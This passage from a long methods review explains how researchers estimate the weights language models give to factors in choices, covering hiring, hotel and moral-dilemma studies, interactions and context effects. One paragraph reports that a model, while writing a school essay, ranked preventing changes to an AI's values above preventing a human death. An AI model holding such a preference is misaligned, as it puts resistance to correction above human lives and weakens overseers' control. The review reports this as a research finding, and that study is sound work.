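A more serious problem is that the human vector is an average over many people. An AMCE of 0.6 for species could mean that everyone spares the people 80% of the time. It could also mean that 80% of participants always spare the people and 20% always spare the pets, in which case each participant is as rigid as a model with an AMCE of 1. The 2023 study suggested that models may make "more uncompromising decisions" than humans, but AMCEs alone can't support this, because the comparison is between a single model and an average of many people.

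The effect on D can be large. The human AMCEs for the six factors that describe the groups are roughly 0.6 for species, 0.6 for number, 0.5 for age, 0.3 for status, 0.2 for fitness and 0.1 for gender. The table compares two imaginary models on these factors, assuming that each scenario tests one factor.

| Imaginary model | AMCEs | Distance from humans | Agreement with a random participant |
|---|---|---|---|
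| Tosses a coin | All 0 | 1.05 | 50% |
| Always sides with the human majority | All 1 | 1.58 | 69% |

The coin-tosser is closer to humans by this measure, although the other model makes the same decision as a human far more often. So a smaller D doesn't by itself mean that a model agrees with people more often, though some of the improvement with size may be real. Comparing decisions scenario by scenario would measure agreement directly.

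Two models can also have the same AMCEs and still disagree about particular scenarios. Finally, the 2023 study dropped replies that didn't clearly pick a case. This removed about a fifth of Llama 2's replies, and a larger version of Llama 2 gave almost no valid answers. If a model declines some kinds of scenario more often than others, the scenarios it answers are no longer a random sample.

Takemoto acknowledges that nobody has yet tested what a reduction in distance means in practice, and that the human data come mostly from Western countries.

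### Willingness to pay

An AMCE is a change in probability, but people who let a model book their hotel may care more about how much of their money it will spend on a view. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, estimated that amount for Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used seven factors from an earlier survey of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. Combining these factors gives 480 possible rooms, which they paired at random into 240 choices.

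They then fitted a logistic rule to each model's choices. *Willingness to pay* is the price increase that would exactly cancel out a feature's contribution to the score:

willingness to pay = −(weight of the feature) / (weight of one dollar)

For GPT-4o, access to the hotel's club added 7.44 to the log-odds and each Hong Kong dollar subtracted 0.0055, so the club was worth about HK$1,349. Dividing one weight by another removes the noise scale, so the ratios can be compared between models.

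| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |

All three models valued the view less than the guests did, and valued the club and free cancellation much more. Unlike AMCEs, however, these figures depend on the logistic formula, under which a feature is worth the same amount in every room and enough money can always make up for its absence. Under the lexicographic rule for flats, no amount of money can make up for a missing feature.

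Rooms in the experiment cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200, so no two differed by more than HK$1,600. Llama's values for the club and for free cancellation are both higher than that, so both come from extending a straight line beyond the data. No pair tested whether Llama would choose a room that cost that much more to get either one.

Sometimes the calculation failed. When the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so the regression had no finite estimate. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying, Gemini's estimated value for the club was HK$92,562, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. The estimate was so large because the calculation divides by the weight on price, which was close to zero. The estimates also depended on wording. Llama's value for the club fell to HK$864 when the prompt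 used a shorter description of it.

Reusens and colleagues also tried four smaller models but left them out of the main results. The problems included always choosing the first room, choices that the factors barely explained, and an apparent preference for higher prices. It was reasonable not to report these models' willingness to pay. But because the study kept only the models whose estimates made economic sense, it can't show how common sensible trade-offs are among language models.

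The study's stated aim was to explain the models' reasoning rather than predict their choices, so it didn't hold out any choices for testing. The weighted-sum rule fitted Gemini's choices very well and Llama's less well. But even for Gemini, the fit is evidence of the exchange rates between factors implied by its choices, not of how it reasons.

### Language models as survey respondents

Researchers ran the studies above to learn about the models, but others use models to learn about people, because conjoint surveys are slow and expensive. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025), for example, proposes surveying perhaps a tenth of the usual number of participants and simulating the rest. For this purpose, an AMCE from simulated answers is useful only if it matches the one that real people's answers would have produced.

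Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, tested this on six published political science studies on topics such as immigration, housing and women in politics. For each human respondent, they created a synthetic one with the same demographic details and showed it the same pairs. They used five fairly cheap models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so stronger models might do better.

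The synthetic respondents did best at matching people on the share of chosen options that had each level. All five models passed both tests of this match in all 13 experiments, but the tests are very easy to pass. One required a distance below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an experiment draws levels evenly and independently, even a respondent who tosses a coin for every pair will be within about 0.24 of people who decide entirely on one factor. The other test was a correlation across all levels, which comes partly from the experiment's design, because a level of a two-level factor will appear in about half the chosen options and a level of a six-level factor in about a sixth, almost regardless of who chooses.

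The AMCEs are a better test, and the results were mixed. The synthetic and human estimates usually had the same sign for around 70% of levels or more, and they correlated strongly in the studies of immigration and climate agreements. But the sizes were often wrong. The typical error frequently exceeded 0.05, the median size of an AMCE in well-known experiments of this kind. For climate agreements, the models got most of the signs right but were still far off on the sizes. Effects within subgroups matched less well than overall effects.

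No model matched individual people's choices closely enough to pass the researchers' test. Even a faithful simulation might have failed, because two people with the same age, sex and education often choose differently. Still, the result means that a good match on averages is little evidence that a synthetic respondent resembles the person it stands for.

The choice of model often changed the estimates by more than their sampling error, while changing the temperature made little difference. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found something similar with nine open-weight models and questions about flights, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's preferred answers stabilised quickly when they repeated the questions, but the answers differed between models, and the choice of model affected them more than the wording did. A researcher who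 used only one of these models might mistake its stable results for accurate ones.

More information about each person may help. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) simulated individual customers in a conjoint study. The simulated customers all answered in much the same way without access to the customers' own product reviews, but their preferences differed when the reviews were included. These differences matter even when estimating only an average, since the AMCE for furniture in the example of the three flat-hunters depended on one person with unusually strong views.

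Hung and colleagues add that their results are probably an upper bound. The six studies are published and widely cited, so the models may have learned the findings in training and repeated them. A conjoint study that collected its human answers after the models' training ended would avoid this problem.

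## When one factor changes the weight of another

An average marginal component effect (AMCE) doesn't show whether a factor's effect depends on the other factors. To find out, researchers have to estimate interactions. This is easy with two factors but gets much harder as the list of factors grows.

### Product terms and baselines

The usual method is to add the product of two factors to the regression. In the earlier flat formula with an interaction, the terms that involve noise are

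−0.4 × noise − 0.3 × price × noise = (−0.4 − 0.3 × price) × noise

The weight of noise is therefore −0.1 in a cheap flat, −0.4 in a medium-priced one and −0.7 in an expensive one. A regression table would list −0.4 as the weight of noise, which is its weight only when price is coded as 0. If the researcher had coded the three prices as 0, 1 and 2 instead of −1, 0 and 1, the table would list −0.1 for the same scores.

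Product terms are easiest to estimate in a *full factorial* design, which includes every combination of levels equally often. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) covers the case of three two-level factors. With their eight combinations, a researcher can estimate seven effects: three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction, which measures how much the interaction between two factors changes with the level of the third.

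Many factors, such as occupation or ethnicity, have no natural zero, so researchers pick a baseline combination and compare the others with it. The conventional interaction effect is what a combination adds beyond the effects of changing each factor alone from the baseline. Egami and Imai (2019), in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, proposed subtracting each factor's average effect instead. They call the result the *average marginal interaction effect* (AMIE):

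AMIE = effect of the combination − average effect of factor 1 − average effect of factor 2

The table applies both definitions to the flat formula, in points of score and with all levels equally common.

| Flat | Conventional, baseline cheap and quiet | Conventional, baseline expensive and noisy | AMIE, either baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, quiet | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Cheap, noisy | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
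| Expensive, quiet | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Expensive, noisy | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |

Under the conventional definition, the baseline determines which flat gets the penalty. The AMIEs show the same pattern whichever baseline is used. Relative to flats with two good or two bad levels, a flat with one of each does 0.6 points better than the average effects of price and noise would suggest. But an AMIE, like an AMCE, depends on how common each level is.

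Egami and Imai reanalysed an experiment in which Ugandan villagers chose between imaginary presidential candidates. Belonging to the voter's ethnic group raised a candidate's chances by 5.3 percentage points on average. The increase was 10.7 points for a member of parliament with a good record, and almost zero for one without.

### Why small samples miss interactions

Ten two-level factors have 10 main effects, 45 two-way interactions and 120 three-way interactions. Including all higher-order interactions, there are 1,023 effects to estimate from 1,024 combinations. With three levels per factor, the two-way interactions alone need 180 coefficients, and there are 59,049 combinations. In a choice between two options, the factors of one option can also interact with those of the other.

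Each interaction is also harder to estimate than a main effect. If a researcher compares 500 flats that have a balcony with 500 that don't, the standard error of the balcony's average effect on the probability of choice is about 0.03. To find out whether a balcony matters more in flats with a park view, the researcher has to split the sample into four groups of 250 and subtract one difference from another. This doubles the standard error to 0.06. If the balcony's effect were 0.10 larger with a park view, the experiment would detect this only about a third of the time. An interaction half as large as a main effect takes about 16 times as much data to detect with the same reliability.

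Testing many interactions also produces false alarms. With 180 tests at the usual 5% level, about nine will be significant by chance even if no interactions exist. In *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments*, Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on simulated data from 2,000 people making eight choices each. The simulations included up to 300 effects, most of them interactions between a factor and the situation in which people chose. Unless real interactions were very rare, ordinary regression missed the fewest of them but produced the most false alarms. HierNet, which allows an interaction only if at least one of the two factors has a main effect, missed the most. A stricter significance threshold and the researchers' own neural-network method balanced the two kinds of error better, but no method was best at avoiding both.

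### Testing for any effect at all

*Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* describes a way to test whether a factor has any effect without testing its interactions one by one. The researcher fits a flexible model with all two-way interactions and adds up the squares of the estimated effects that involve one factor, such as a candidate's gender. The researcher then redraws every candidate's gender at random, keeps the voters' choices and all other factors the same, and repeats the calculation (2,000 times in the paper). If gender has no effect of any kind, the real genders are equivalent to another random draw, so their total should not be unusually large. The p-value is essentially the share of totals that are at least as large as the real one.

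In a survey about candidates for the US Congress, the conventional test of gender's average effect gave a p-value of about 0.9. The original study had concluded that gender discrimination was limited to presidential elections. The new test gave a p-value of about 0.03. The largest interactions involved the candidate's gender and party together with the voter's party or interest in politics, so gender probably did matter, but its effects largely cancelled out on average. Part of the new test's advantage came from giving extra weight to the interaction between gender and party, a choice based on the presidential data. But adding that interaction to the conventional test only lowered its p-value to 0.40.

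The test doesn't show the size or direction of an effect. It also can't establish an interaction for a factor with a clear average effect, because the average effect alone can make the p-value small. For such a factor, researchers can compare how well the regression fits with and without its interaction terms.

### How Shapley values divide an interaction

Other methods explain one decision at a time by dividing the model's output among the factors. The most common division is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of a group among its members. Let ν(T) be the output when only the factors in the set T are present. In the form given by Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, the share of factor i among n factors is

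φᵢ = Σ [ν(T with i) − ν(T)] / (n × C(n − 1, t))

The sum covers every set T of the other factors, t is the number of factors in T, and C(n − 1, t) is the number of sets of that size. The result is the average change in the output when factor i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the factors one at a time.

The earlier lending rule requires both a steady income and a guarantor. Whichever factor is added first contributes nothing and the second contributes 1, so each has a Shapley value of ½. The table compares this rule with two others.

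| Rule | Income only | Guarantor only | Both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires both | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | +1 |
| Accepts either | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| Half a point for each | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |

The rules produce the same Shapley values for an applicant who has both factors, even though they treat other applicants very differently. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains why. If the factors are independent, each factor's Shapley value is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. *InstaSHAP* (2025) points out that when factors are correlated, the values also mix interactions with overlaps in the information the factors carry.

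Equal shares are a reasonable way to assign credit, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if a factor changed. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of

f = X₁ + 2 × X₂ × X₃

where the factors are independent, each has an average of 0, and all three equal 1 in the case at hand. Each has a Shapley value of 1, so they tie as the main driver. Yet setting X₁ to 0 would lower the output by 1, and setting X₂ or X₃ to 0 would lower it by 2.

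Researchers can tell the three lending rules apart by reporting the interaction separately, as in the last column of the table. For two factors, the interaction is the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither.

### Interactions between words

When the factors are the words of a text, nobody can check every interaction. A 300-word film review contains 44,850 pairs of words and about 4.5 million groups of three. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) makes the search manageable by assuming that only a few of these groups matter. The method replaces many different sets of words with a placeholder, records how the model's output changes, and looks for a small set of interactions that reproduces the changes. In one of the paper's examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive contributions,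 while SPEX identifies them as a pair. Treating them as a pair makes more sense, because hiding "never" turns the model's verdict from positive to negative. SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs, and it reconstructed models' outputs up to 20% more accurately than additive methods.

A follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), found that when a large group of words interacted strongly, smaller groups within it usually did too. Decision trees learn this pattern well, so the researchers fitted trees to the model's outputs and extracted the interactions from the trees. This required about a tenth as many calls to the model as SPEX, and about 200 terms preserved nearly all of the trees' accuracy.

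Thies and colleagues also use trees, and their method had lower errors than earlier methods across 54 datasets. It can add a correction for whatever the trees missed. The correction usually helps with pairs when there are few inputs, but it can make estimates for larger groups worse because random error grows quickly with group size. They recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, which would include most lists of decision factors.

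These results suggest that it may be possible to find a model's important interactions without testing them all. But they come from small models and from deleting parts of one input at a time, so they don't show how many interactions a large model uses when it weighs price against noise across many flats.

### Gemini as a recruiter

The hiring experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues was large enough to detect interactions that most conjoint experiments would miss. The researchers work at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, and based their profiles and project descriptions on real ones. They paired software developers with projects in 172,800 combinations. For each one, they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, in French, to rate the probability of hiring from 0 to 10 and briefly justify the score. They repeated each request three times at a temperature of zero and averaged the scores, which had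 a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3.

They then estimated how much each departure from an ideal candidate changed the score. The ideal candidate matched the project in every way and had a European male name, a master's degree and a strong reputation on the platform.

| Departure from the ideal candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No record on the platform | −1.2 |
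| Quite different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the target | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.06 |
| Female European name | +0.002 |
| Arabic male name | +0.001 |

The last two effects were not statistically significant. The researchers tested whether the other factors had the same weights in Gemini's decisions about each group by adding the product of group membership and each other factor to the regression. This is equivalent to fitting a separate regression for each group and comparing the weights.

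An ideal candidate with an Arabic name scored 0.026 points less than one with a European male name. But the penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller for Arabic names, and the penalty for having no record on the platform was 0.068 points larger. Adding these estimates gives the following differences.

| Candidate | Arabic name compared with European male name |
|---|---|
| Ideal | −0.026 |
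| Ideal except for too little experience | +0.045 |
| Ideal except for no record on the platform | −0.094 |
| Ideal except for both | −0.023 |

Gemini also penalised women more than men for charging too little and for having worked in a different industry, but less for inexperience and for charging too much. It penalised candidates with only a bachelor's degree less for inexperience and slightly more for lacking skills.

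The weights also varied with the project. Inexperience and rates that missed the target lowered scores more when the project came from a large company. Skills, experience and reputation counted for more in remote projects, where candidates with female or Arabic names also received slightly lower scores. The recruiter's gender made little difference.

### Small effects and fairness

The differences between groups are too small to support Hoffmann and colleagues' strong conclusion that Gemini applied "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to them. The penalty for inexperience was 2.25 points for a European male name and about 2.18 for an Arabic one. Even the largest difference in the table above, 0.094, is 7% of a standard deviation.

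Statistical significance means little here because the sample was so large. If the 172,800 pairs were independent, a difference of about 0.012 points between two groups' penalties for inexperience would be significant. The researchers accounted for similarities between scores for the same project, but they also tested dozens of interactions. They write that penalties were more severe for minority candidates with weaker signals, such as a lower reputation or a partial skill match. Their estimates for candidates with Arabic names fit this claim for reputation, but Gemini was more lenient towards these candidates when their skills or experience fell short.

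The near-zero average effect of Arabic names combines cases in which the name helped with cases in which it hurt, so it isn't evidence of equal treatment. The largest disadvantage in the table is for newcomers with no record on the platform. Some individual effects could also be larger than the average. A difference of 0.094 might mean that about nine in 100 candidates lost a full point and the rest lost nothing. Whether this would change who gets hired depends on how often candidates are that close to a cut-off, which the experiment didn't measure.

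The weighted sum's good fit doesn't show that the scores are fair. The interaction between Arabic names and inexperience accounts for only about 0.015% of the variation in scores, so R-squared would be 0.90 with or without it.

That figure is also weaker evidence of an additive rule than it seems. Repeated scores for the same pair differed in only 2.5% of cases, and by one point at most, so randomness can explain less than 1% of the variation. Most of the 10% that the weighted sum did not explain must come from interactions or from overall differences between projects, which the regression left out. The random forest, with an R-squared of 0.93, explained only part of that 10%. It had the same inputs as the regression, and the researchers tested it on the data they had used to fit it. The small gap between the two therefore does not show how many interactions remain or which of the two would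 better predict new scores.

The near-zero average effects of names also didn't hold for another occupation. When the researchers repeated the experiment for writers of search-optimised web content, female names significantly lowered the score on average, and Arabic names raised it slightly.

### Scoring and ranking

Recruiters often compare candidates instead of scoring them one at a time. Hoffmann and colleagues also drew random groups of three developers and asked Gemini to rank them for a project. They expressed each weight as a share of the total to compare the rankings with the scores. In the rankings, skills became by far the most important factor, experience and reputation lost much of their share, and names, education and previous employers gained a larger share.

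The change of scale may explain some of this. A candidate can fall by at most two places in a ranking of three, which limits the effect of large penalties and makes small ones relatively larger. But the change of scale can't explain why skills came to matter more than experience, since inexperience had lowered scores three times as much as very different skills had.

The researchers suggest that names matter more in rankings because they help separate similar candidates. Few of their random groups would have contained near-identical candidates, since two random profiles match on experience, skills, reputation and rate only about once in 225 pairs. But candidates with different strengths could still have been almost equal overall. The paper's appendix prints the scoring prompt again in place of the ranking prompt, so readers can't check whether the wording contributed to the shift. Whatever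 the cause, a company that tested only Gemini's scores would have underestimated how much names influenced its rankings.

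## When the prompt changes the weights

In the hiring experiment, Gemini's weights varied with the project and with whether the prompt asked for scores or a ranking. Both are part of the *context*, which is everything in the prompt other than the listed factors, including the wording, the layout, the order of the options and any stated purpose. Anyone who estimates weights with one prompt and applies them to another assumes that differences in context don't change the weights.

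### Shifts, new weights and reversals

Suppose a model chooses between a standard flat and a premium flat, which is larger but more expensive. Some prompts mention that the user has just had a pay rise. Let K be 1 if the prompt mentions it and 0 if not, and let Δ stand for the premium flat's level minus the standard flat's. This regression allows the remark to affect the choice in several ways:

log-odds of premium = a + b·K + w₁·Δprice + w₂·Δsize + d₁·K·Δprice + d₂·K·Δsize

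If only b differs from zero, the remark **shifts** every choice towards the premium flat by the same amount. If d₁ or d₂ differs from zero, the remark **changes a weight**. For example, the weight of price goes from w₁ to w₁ + d₁. If w₁ and w₁ + d₁ have opposite signs, the remark **reverses a preference**, because the model prefers the cheaper of two otherwise identical flats in one context and the more expensive one in the other.

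The table starts from weights of −2.0 for price and 0.8 for size. The premium flat is always one step more expensive.

| Effect of the remark | Log-odds of premium, one step larger | Log-odds of premium, two steps larger |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Shift of 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Weight of size rises to 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Weight of price becomes +0.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

In the first pair, all three effects make the model switch to the premium flat, so a changed choice doesn't show which effect occurred. Varying the size distinguishes the shift from the new weight on size. But the reversal adds 2.5 in both columns, so it looks like a shift until the researcher also varies the difference in price.

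A single list of weights works across contexts only if changing the context just adds a constant to the weighted sum, and predicting choices then still requires a separate constant for each context. If the context changes only how consistently the model chooses, the weights change, but the ratios between them stay the same.

### Treats and replacements

A recent theory by the economist Pedro Bordalo and his colleagues predicts that context changes how much weight people give each factor. In this theory, a shopper classifies a purchase as a pleasure or a practical need, depending on which past purchases it resembles. The shopper then pays more attention to quality for a pleasure and to price for a need. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 language models against this theory.

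Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote descriptions of 100 products, such as a chef's knife, at five levels of price and quality. GPT 5.4 scored the quality of each description without seeing the price. The models then chose between neighbouring levels, where the premium option typically cost a little over twice as much as the standard one. Some prompts included only the user's need for the product. Others added one of five kinds of cue, each with a pleasure version and a practical version. In the pleasure version of one cue, the user had finished a demanding project and felt like a treat, while in the practical version the user was making an ordinary purchase. In another cue, the user was paying with a gift card or from a checking account. Including versions that varied the premium option's price or quality, there were about 140,000 trials.

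The researchers fitted a regression much like the one for flats:

log-odds of premium = β_H·H + β_R·log r + β_HR·H·log r + controls

H is 1 for a pleasure cue and 0 for a practical one, and r is either a multiplier on the premium option's price or the ratio of the two quality scores. The controls include a constant for each pair of options and a term for their order. β_H measures the shift, and β_HR measures the change in the weight on r. The theory predicts a positive β_HR in both cases, because a pleasure cue should weaken the negative effect of price and strengthen the positive effect of quality.

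All 12 models chose the premium option more often with pleasure cues than with practical cues, on average more than twice as often. Calling the purchase a treat had the largest effect (an increase of 248%) and the gift card had the smallest (36%). Without a cue, the models' choices were much closer to those with pleasure cues than to those with practical cues, so most of the gap came from practical cues making the models choose the premium option less often.

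The weights did not follow the theory nearly as well. Token probabilities aren't available for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so this analysis covers ten models and five kinds of cue, or 50 combinations. Both weights changed as predicted in 26% of the combinations, only one did in 62%, and neither did in 12%. If each weight had moved up or down at random, both would have changed as predicted in about 25%. No model matched the theory for all five kinds of cue. Every model still preferred lower prices and higher quality under both kinds of cue.

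However, this count is stricter than one form of the theory, which predicts only that the *ratio* of the quality weight to the price weight, ignoring signs, will rise. Suppose a pleasure cue changes the price weight from −2 to −1 and the quality weight from 1 to 0.8. Only the price weight has moved as predicted, but the ratio has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. A cue that makes a model more consistent would strengthen both weights and also count as half a success. Cues about how the product would be used strengthened both weights in Qwen 3 8B and weakened both in Gemma 3 27B, so some of the 62% may come from changes in consistency. Comparing the ratios would help separate these cases.

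The size of the shift also varied. In tests on seven smaller open-weight models, cues moved the log-odds less when the model already had a clear preference without a cue. A uniform shift would move the log-odds by the same amount whatever the initial preference. Cues had the most effect on products that were neither obviously practical, like dish soap, nor obviously pleasurable, like watercolour paints. Sun and colleagues also placed eight other shopping problems, without answers, before a problem that had no cue. When all eight had pleasure cues, the models chose the premium option 74% of the time, compared with 49% when all eight had practical cues. These results fit the idea that models first classify the purchase, although other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

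Larger models weren't reliably less sensitive to cues. The two largest of four Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smallest, but Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive as Gemma 3 4B. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more sensitive than the largest Qwen 3 model. Reasoning before answering didn't reduce the cues' effect in any of the Qwen 3 models and increased it in two. With reasoning, both weights changed as predicted in all four, but only for the cue that practically told the model what to focus on.

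This sensitivity need not be a flaw. A user who calls a purchase a treat has said something about what they want, and the researchers suggest that models may be inferring the user's preferences. If so, the purpose of the purchase is relevant, and a good summary of the model's choices should include it.

### The same choice in a news article and a Reddit post

In shopping, the cue describes the user, but in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), the prompt changed the task the model was choosing for. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no stated task. They could reason briefly before answering.

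In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, from "better vibes" to life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the model's choices differed between each pair of contexts. The choices differed significantly in 37% of all the tests, and in 31% of the tests on the two more objective traits, democracy and life expectancy.

They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with paraphrased questions and with different temperatures to see whether any change to the prompt would do this. Paraphrasing had a significant effect in 10% of tests and temperature in 5%, the rate expected by chance at the usual threshold. Context had an effect in 37% for the same model. But this test combines the changes across 105 pairs of countries, so a paraphrase that moved some pairs one way and others the opposite way could appear to have little effect.

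The second experiment comes closer to measuring weights. The models chose between 50 outcomes, such as preventing a death in a particular region, receiving a sum of money, saving 100 elephants or stopping an AI from being shut down. The researchers used the choices in each context to estimate a score for every outcome, with "no change" fixed at zero. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, mainly because the models agreed about large differences, such as the one between curing a disease and nuclear war.

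The exchange rates between outcomes were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The monetary value of a human life varied by a factor of about 1.9. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for none of them when it was writing a news article or had no stated task.

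A change in consistency alone can't explain these figures, because it would cancel out of the ratios. Sampling error probably explains some of the variation, since the highest of five noisy estimates will exceed the lowest even if nothing has changed. Denominators close to zero may also explain some of it, but the rates for money should avoid that problem because they use outcomes of $1 million and $100 million.

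All five models favoured richer countries more when the prompt had no task than they did on average, and the rankings of outcomes under that prompt were the second most unusual, after those for Reddit posts, so it wasn't a neutral midpoint. Trhlik and colleagues don't determine whether the contexts change what a model prefers or what it guesses the user expects. A model writing a Reddit post may simply choose what it thinks a Reddit user would say. Either way, weights estimated without a task may not predict the choices a model makes during one.

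### Adding an option

The other options on a list are also part of the context in which a model judges any two of them. A rule with fixed weights scores each option separately, so under the logistic formula the odds of choosing A rather than B are

P(A) / P(B) = e^(V(A) − V(B))

whatever else is available. Choice theorists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. *DeepHalo* (2026) describes departures from it by adding terms to an option's score for each other option on the list, then for each pair of other options, and so on. Fixed weights require all of these extra terms to be zero.

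Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this property in Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The tasks included using a short message to identify what a bank customer wanted. The researchers measured the log-odds between the right answer and its strongest rival before and after adding one option. All five kinds of added option changed the log-odds, typically by between 0.20 and 0.52 after correction for random variation between identical requests. Even an unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, changed them by about 0.2. With 255 options on the list, the typical change was about 1.

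The changes rarely affected the outcome. Adding one option changed the top choice for 5–6% of the bank messages, or 15% if the new option was a paraphrase of the rival. A small Qwen model that read all the options in its prompt was much less stable than Jev. One added option changed its log-odds by 0.7 to 1.1. Another small model, which scored each option separately, hardly changed at all. Asking Jev a yes-or-no question about each option also removed the problem, but picking the option with the highest "yes" probability was right 8.7 percentage points less often.

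Breaking independence doesn't always count against fixed weights. When the researchers added a paraphrase of the rival answer, the logistic formula treated it as a separate third answer and implied that the right answer's probability should fall from 0.66 to about 0.49. It fell only to 0.64, which seems sensible because the paraphrase wasn't a new answer. A rule with fixed weights can produce this result if the random errors in its scores are similar for similar options. The weights may then be right even though the logistic formula is wrong about the errors.

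The *attraction effect*, which marketing researchers led by Joel Huber described in people in 1982, is harder to reconcile with fixed weights. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024), for example, a model has to hire a nurse.

| Candidate | Years of clinical decision-making | Years of patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A (target) | 3 | 6 |
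| B (competitor) | 6 | 3 |
| C (decoy) | 2 | 5 |

C is worse than A in both respects but better than B at patient care. The attraction effect occurs if adding C makes the model *more* likely to choose A. No rule that scores each candidate separately can produce this effect, even with random errors in the scores, as long as the errors don't depend on who else is on the list. Whenever A outscores both B and C, it would also have beaten B alone. Adding C can therefore only lower A's chance of being chosen or leave it unchanged.

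Valkanova and Yordanov tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both since superseded, on six occupations and averaged the results over every order of the candidates. Adding the decoy made the models more likely to choose the target in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and occupation. The exception was GPT-4 choosing a mechanical engineer, where a different decoy produced the effect. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect. The researchers point out that applicants could exploit it by submitting a second, slightly worse CV under another name.

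*Instructed to Bias* (2023) had already used decoys to study choices between products that differed in price and quality. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, found the attraction effect in several GPT models, along with the *compromise effect*, in which an option becomes more likely to be chosen when the others make it look like the middle choice. With Jev, by contrast, when Rajput and colleagues added an option similar to the rival, it took probability from the rival instead of making the rival more attractive. But they didn't design the added option to be clearly worse than the rival, so this wasn't a direct test of the attraction effect. Results for older GPT models may not hold for current ones.

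When the effect does occur, the model may still be applying fixed weights, but to something other than the listed levels. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that scoring options by their *rank* on each factor can produce this effect. With only two nurses, A and B each rank first on one qualification and second on the other, so they tie. When C joins, A's ranks stay the same, but B drops from second to third for patient care, so A wins. The weight on each rank hasn't changed, but no fixed weights on years of experience can reproduce both choices.

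Estimated weights can also change with the number of options listed. *PriceBench*, a comparison of 29 models on hotel choices, estimated GPT-5.4's weight on the logarithm of price as −7.02 with two hotels and −4.91 with three. For one Qwen3 model, the weight went from −0.40 to −2.20. These are raw weights, so they may have changed because the models chose more or less consistently, even if the models traded price against quality in the same way.

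### Order, blank lines and invisible characters

The order of options carries no information about them, but it often affects which one a model chooses. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, listing a product first raised its chance of being chosen by 90 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Nano and lowered it by 35 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The effect for people was 4 points and not statistically significant. With up to 160 candidates, most models in *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) chose mainly from the early part of the list, even when the researchers reversed the numbering. Some newer models are less affected by order on short lists. In *PriceBench*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first-listed hotel about half the time, while five small models chose it 88% to 100% of the time.

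Showing each pair in both orders prevents order from favouring one option, but it also pulls the results towards 50%. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), position decided about 42% of the comparisons between texts. Suppose a model prefers one kind of text in 80% of the pairs that it decides by content. Its overall share for that kind will be

0.58 × 0.80 + 0.42 × 0.50 = 0.67

The same thing happens to weights if a regression leaves out the order. Suppose flat A has an advantage of 1 in log-odds, and whichever flat is listed first gains 3. The model then chooses A with probability 0.98 when A is first and 0.12 when it is second. The average is 0.55, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.2. A regression with a term for the order would recover the value of 1.

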